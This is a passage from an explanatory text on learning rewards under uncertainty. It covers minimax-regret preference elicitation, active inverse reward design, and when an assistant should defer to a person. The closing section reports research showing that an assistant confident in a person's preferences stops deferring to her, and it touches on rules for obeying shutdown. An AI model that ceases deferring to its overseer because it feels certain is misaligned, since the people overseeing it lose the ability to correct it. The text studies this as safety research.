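A designer may want a guarantee that holds for every reward on a list, rather than a penalty on uncertain scores. Chakraborty and Ma (2026) study how much data this takes in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*. The learner knows a finite list of N possible rewards, each between 0 and 1. It sees example answers from a demonstrator who may be far from optimal, but no comparisons or scores. The policy must do almost as well as the demonstrator under every reward on the list, even the least favorable one.

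If the policy gives a single answer, a shortfall of at most ε requires a number of examples proportional to 1/ε² in the worst case. If it may give k answers and the best one counts, the number is proportional only to 1/ε. For any k of at least 2, Chakraborty and Ma prove that

(8 ln(N/δ) + 1) / ε

examples are enough with probability 1 − δ. For 1,000 rewards, a shortfall of 0.05 and 95% confidence, that is about 1,600 examples. A million rewards would require about 2,700, so a longer list costs little extra data.

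The difference comes from hedging. Suppose only one of two answers is right and the demonstrator gives it 60% of the time. A policy limited to one answer must learn which is slightly more common, but a policy allowed two can give both. Under a single fixed reward, allowing more answers further reduces the number of examples needed. This further reduction can disappear when the guarantee must hold for every reward and the permitted shortfall is much smaller than 1/k.

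These results are theorems that have not been tested on language models, and they assume that the true reward is on the list. They also evaluate only the best of the k answers, so someone has to recognise which one that is. A person choosing between two drafts may be able to do this. If a learned reward model chooses instead, its errors can again determine which answer the user receives.

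## Deciding whether to act or ask

Every rule so far works with the data the robot already has. But the robot's owner may be only a phone call away, and one answer from her could remove much of the uncertainty that these rules guard against. The robot therefore also has to decide when to act, when to ask, and when to leave the decision to her. Research on eliciting preferences suggests the following procedure:

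1. Check whether one plan is best under every consistent reward. If so, act on it.
2. If not, find the plan with the smallest largest regret. If that loss is tolerable, act on the plan.
3. Otherwise, ask the question that reduces this loss most even if the less helpful answer comes back. Then start again with the smaller consistent set.
4. If no question is worth its cost, or no answer would help enough, defer, which means handing the decision to the person.

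The first two steps need only one calculation. *RIGA* (2023) points out that if the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero, the plan that achieves it is optimal by the person's own standards. Otherwise, the system asks questions until the regret falls below a chosen tolerance. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) notes that a system may also stop when further questions become too burdensome.

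### One question on the new map

On the robot's new map, plans P, Q and R are each best under some reward function consistent with the observed choices, so the robot can't stop at the first step. Minimax regret selects P, which could score 6 points less than Q. If the designer tolerates a loss of at most 2 points, the robot has to ask.

To compare P with R, the robot can ask whether the owner would rather cross one unseen cell or take six extra steps. She should prefer the cell if u is above −6 and the steps if it is below. The table shows how far each plan's value falls below the best plan's, under the weights that make the difference largest.

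| Her answer | Range of u | Regret of P | Regret of Q | Regret of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the cell | −6 to 10 | 8 − 6 = 2 | 22 − 4 = 18 | 22 − 6 = 16 |
| Take the steps | −10 to −6 | 8 − 2 = 6 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 8 − 6 = 2 |

Either answer cuts the smallest achievable worst-case regret from 6 to 2. The robot can then take P if she prefers the cell, and Q or R if she prefers the steps.

A second question would reduce the regret to zero. If she prefers the cell, the robot can ask her to choose between P and Q. If she prefers the steps, it only needs to ask whether g is above −4, which is a question about familiar ground. But if each call bothers her as much as three extra steps, only the first question is worth asking, because it reduces the largest possible loss by 4 points and the second would reduce it by only 2.

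A robot that used plain maximin would have no such reason to ask. If g is −6 and u is −10, no plan is worth more than 6, and an owner with those weights would answer accordingly, so no series of questions can guarantee the robot more than the 6 points R already guarantees. A robot that uses regret has a reason to ask because regret includes what it might miss by taking R.

### Which question to ask

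The robot could have asked about a different number of steps. The last column of the next table gives the expected information in the answer, assuming that every u from −10 to 10 is equally likely and the owner makes no mistakes.

| Extra steps compared with one unseen cell | Regret if she prefers the cell | Regret if she prefers the steps | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 1.00 |
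| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.47 |

Asking about four steps is slightly better than asking about six, because one of its possible answers settles the matter. But the six-step question is easier to answer, since the owner can compare plans P and R on the map.

The most informative question here, which splits the range of u in half, is the worst one. If she prefers the plain route, the regret stays at 6. A robot that plans with the average reward would take P after either answer, so the question couldn't change its plan.

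Regan and Boutilier found a similar difference between learning the reward and choosing a good policy. When they chose questions by their effect on regret, regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, although 67.8% of the original uncertainty about the reward remained. Questions that always halved the widest remaining range left only 15.6% of the uncertainty, but many of them had little to do with the decision. With regret-based questions, they found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50, and the rest mostly served to prove that it was near-optimal.

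Planning several questions in advance is harder than choosing them one at a time. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) shows that finding the set of questions that minimises worst-case regret is generally NP-hard when the options are discrete, so choosing one question at a time is a practical compromise.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that low regret on one set of options doesn't guarantee low regret on another, and the same applies to maps. Suppose the owner has said she prefers crossing the cell to taking six extra steps, so u is at least −6. On a new map, a route that crosses three unseen cells to save ten steps could still be anywhere from 8 points worse than the alternative to 40 points better, so the robot has to repeat the procedure.

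An accurate estimate of the weights does carry over. The same paper shows how to get one from regret by treating every possible direction of the weights as an option. If the estimate ŵ and the true weights w both have length 1, the regret is 1 − ŵ·w, which equals half the squared distance between them. So if the largest regret is ε²/2, the error in the weights is at most ε.

### Questions about written rewards

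*Active Inverse Reward Design*, by Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, adds questions to inverse reward design, which treats a written reward function as evidence about the intended one. The original method learns mainly which behaviour the designer considers best in the training environment. In the active version, the designer chooses from a small set of reward functions, none of which needs to produce the best behaviour.

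In their example, Alice designs a flight-booking assistant. She wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. In training, the reward she writes leads the assistant to the right flight, a $7 nonstop daytime one, so she doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. The method then offers her two rewards that both ignore stops. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She would not have booked either, but choosing the $8 flight reveals that she dislikes flying overnight.

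The method selects the question with the highest expected information gain:

uncertainty about her answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the true reward were known.

The second term accounts for people's mistakes. Without it, the method might choose a question that she would answer at random whatever she wanted. Information gain is a sensible criterion when the reward will be used in many environments, though the delivery example shows that it can pick a poor question for a single decision.

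Mindermann and colleagues tested two kinds of queries. In a discrete query, a person picks from a short list of complete reward functions. In a feature query, the person sets a few weights while the rest stay fixed. The tests covered flight shopping with 100 flights and navigation on a 10 × 10 grid, each with 20 features. After as few as five queries, even small queries chosen at random led to less regret in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, and choosing the queries actively helped much more.

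In a harder test, the true reward contained interactions between features. The method could learn these from questions about simple linear rewards, as long as it allowed for interactions when interpreting the answers. When it wrongly assumed a linear reward, its uncertainty became low but it still had high regret in new environments, so an agent that stopped asking once its uncertainty was low would have stopped too early.

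*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extends the questions to batches of environments that the agent meets in use, and has the agent plan cautiously while it is still learning. The person answers each query separately for every environment in the batch, and the resulting posterior becomes the prior for the next batch. To plan cautiously, the agent either assumes the worst of several sampled rewards in each state or subtracts a penalty for their variance.

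The earlier method, using a single environment, came close to the best performance after about 50 queries but never fully identified the reward. The new method, using batches of ten environments, identified it after one query. But that query required ten separate answers, and Liampas used only one of the ways to select queries that take less computation, so the comparison doesn't show the earlier method at its best.

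The cautious planner chose routes with less uncertain rewards, but it gave up a lot of reward while the posterior was still wide and sometimes stayed near the start. Subtracting the variance itself worked better than subtracting 100 times the variance or taking the worst sample.

Liampas also introduced new features with each of six batches. The agent reached the best performance after about 40 answers, which is encouraging but puzzling, because with ten answers per batch the last features had not yet appeared. The agent was choosing from a fixed list of complete rewards, so learning some weights may have identified the rest. If so, the result is little evidence of how the agent would handle terrain whose weight is unrelated to the others.

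### Questions about single actions

A robot can also ask what to do in a particular situation. In *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013), the robot starts with a finite list of candidate rewards and a probability for each. For each action in each state, it adds up the probabilities of the candidates under which that action is best. It then asks for the right action in the state whose highest total is smallest. The robot raises the probability of the candidates that match the answer and lowers the others, but doesn't rule any out, because the answer may be wrong.

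If there are N candidates, the probability of settling on the wrong one after t answers is at most

N(1 − λ)^t.

The number λ depends on how often the person errs and how well the available questions separate the candidates. The required number of answers grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, N. With two actions and a person who errs 10% of the time, λ is about 0.1 under the most favourable conditions, so 500 candidates require about 92 answers for 95% confidence. A thousand times as many candidates would require only 69 more answers.

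This guarantee requires the robot to overestimate how often the person errs. The robot also needs a list of candidate rewards that includes the true one, and each candidate must have only one best action in each state. Melo and Lopes acknowledge that if the candidates cover every possible policy, an answer about one state gives no information about the others. The robot then has to ask about every state, and choosing the order carefully barely helps.

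In the experiments, the robot had 500 candidate reward functions, including the true one, and 10% of the answers it received were wrong. It needed only about 10 questions in a driving simulation with 16,875 states and about 20 in a maze with 900 states. The maze was probably harder because its only reward was at the goal, so many candidates led to the same actions. How quickly the robot learns depends heavily on which candidates it starts with, and the experiments don't show what happens when the true reward isn't among them.

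### Learning from surprises

An agent can propose a plan and wait for an objection instead of asking in advance. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that works for the same person on a series of tasks. Each task has its own known reward, but the person also has unknown preferences θ that stay the same across tasks. If the agent's policy is more than ε worse than the best one, the person is surprised and demonstrates what she would have done.

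The agent encloses all the preferences that are still possible in an ellipsoid and plans with its centre, c. Let x be the feature counts of its policy, x* those of the demonstration and R the task's reward. A surprise means that

(θ + R)·(x* − x) > ε.

But the agent preferred its own policy under c, so

(c + R)·(x* − x) ≤ 0.

Subtracting gives (θ − c)·(x* − x) > ε. The true preferences therefore lie on a known side of a cut through the centre, and the agent can shrink the ellipsoid as in the ellipsoid method for finding the maximin policy. A small region around θ always survives, so the ellipsoid can't shrink forever. With d unknown weights between −1 and 1, and feature counts whose sizes add up to at most 1, the number of surprises is at most

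2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε).

For ε = 0.1, the bound is about 48 surprises with two weights and about 1,060 with ten. It holds even if an opponent picks the tasks. Amin and colleagues also prove that for every method, the worst-case number of surprises is at least proportional to d ln(1/ε). If the agent can choose the tasks, the number of demonstrations depends only on ln(1/ε), because the agent can run a binary search on all the weights at once.

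The bound limits the number of surprises but not how bad each one is. The delivery robot would first propose plan P if it planned with the centre of the set. That is fine if the owner checks the proposal before the robot leaves. If she discovers the problem only when the robot sinks into a swamp, losing the robot counts as one surprise. An agent that can do permanent damage needs either a review before it acts or a cautious plan to follow until the review happens.

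### What asking cannot fix

A robot can ask only about differences it can represent. If its camera classifies the unseen terrain as grass, the robot has no weight u to ask about, and it may conclude that one plan is best under every consistent reward. The procedure then stops at the first step with a calculated regret of zero. Mindermann and colleagues similarly note that their questions can't reveal the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment. They suggest designing environments that contain the feature, but someone must first realise that it matters.

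Answers can also be wrong. If u is −10 and the owner mistakenly says she prefers the cell to six extra steps, the robot takes P expecting to lose at most 2 points, but it could lose 6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she would make this mistake only about 2% of the time, compared with 27% if u were −7, when the mistake matters less. But these rates apply only if she knows what the terrain is like. If she has never seen it, her answer may be a guess, and asking her again won't help. The experiments on active inverse reward design don't show how well people answer, since both versions used simulated answers.

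The designer can treat asking the owner and waiting for her answer as another plan, with its own value under each reward function. Suppose she would always pick the best plan, but the delay in reaching her would lose 5 points. Asking then has a regret of 5 under every reward function, which is better than plan P's largest regret of 6. If the delay would lose 7 points, the robot should take P. In an emergency there may be no time to ask, so the designer has to choose a fallback in advance, and stopping isn't always the safest one.

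### Why an assistant might defer

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, ask when an assistant whose only aim is to serve a person's preferences would leave a decision to her. The assistant can carry out a new plan x, keep the status quo o, or defer and let her choose between them. If V is her true valuation and she never errs, deferring is worth

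E[max(V(x), V(o))],

which is at least as much as the average value of either x or o. Deferring is therefore always optimal for an uncertain assistant. If the assistant knows exactly what she wants but she sometimes errs, deferring can only make things worse. Uncertainty is thus necessary for an assistant to defer to a fallible person, but it isn't sufficient.

The benefit of deferring can be small, as the delivery robot example shows. Let x be plan P and o be plan R, and suppose every u from −10 to 10 is equally likely. P is worth 12 on average and R is worth 6. An owner who knows u and never errs would switch to R whenever u is below −6, which raises the average to 12.4. If she picked the wrong plan 5% of the time, however much the plans differed in value, the average would be 12.06. If her error rate were above about 6%, the robot would do better to take P without consulting her.

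Penalising communication also weakens the case for deferring. With any penalty, an assistant that is certain of a person's preferences never defers to her, even if she makes no mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a person who wants to keep her supervisory role shouldn't penalise messages. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, an assistant with a single best estimate of the preferences never deferred, while assistants that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

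Their second argument concerns people who have no complete ranking of their options. Suppose the owner cares about both speed and wear on the robot, but has no fixed rate for trading one against the other. If P is faster and R causes less wear, the two plans may be incomparable for her. If a form forces her to choose, she may choose P one day and R the next. An assistant that assumes she has a single utility function will interpret the inconsistency as error, and if it is also confident about her preferences, it will stop deferring to her.

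Benavoli and colleagues want people to be able to answer that two options are incomparable. The assistant would keep several utility functions and rank one action above another only when all of them support that ranking. They prove that if the person makes no mistakes, no other action ranks above deferring to that person. But this only makes deferring permissible, because the assistant may be unable to rank it against acting. To make the assistant ask, the designer must add a rule such as "when undecided, defer".

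If the owner has a definite view of the terrain, the robot can narrow the range of u by asking more questions. But if she has no settled trade-off between speed and wear, there is no correct weight to infer, and the robot should show her the options instead.

The argument assumes that the assistant has no aims of its own, that it maximises expected utility with Bayesian probabilities, and that it has the right model of the person's mistakes. It also assumes that she reports her preferences honestly and that the status quo remains available while she decides. Even then, the reason to defer weakens as the assistant becomes more certain, whether or not its certainty is justified. For shutdown commands, Benavoli and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which obeying takes priority over any amount of success at the task.
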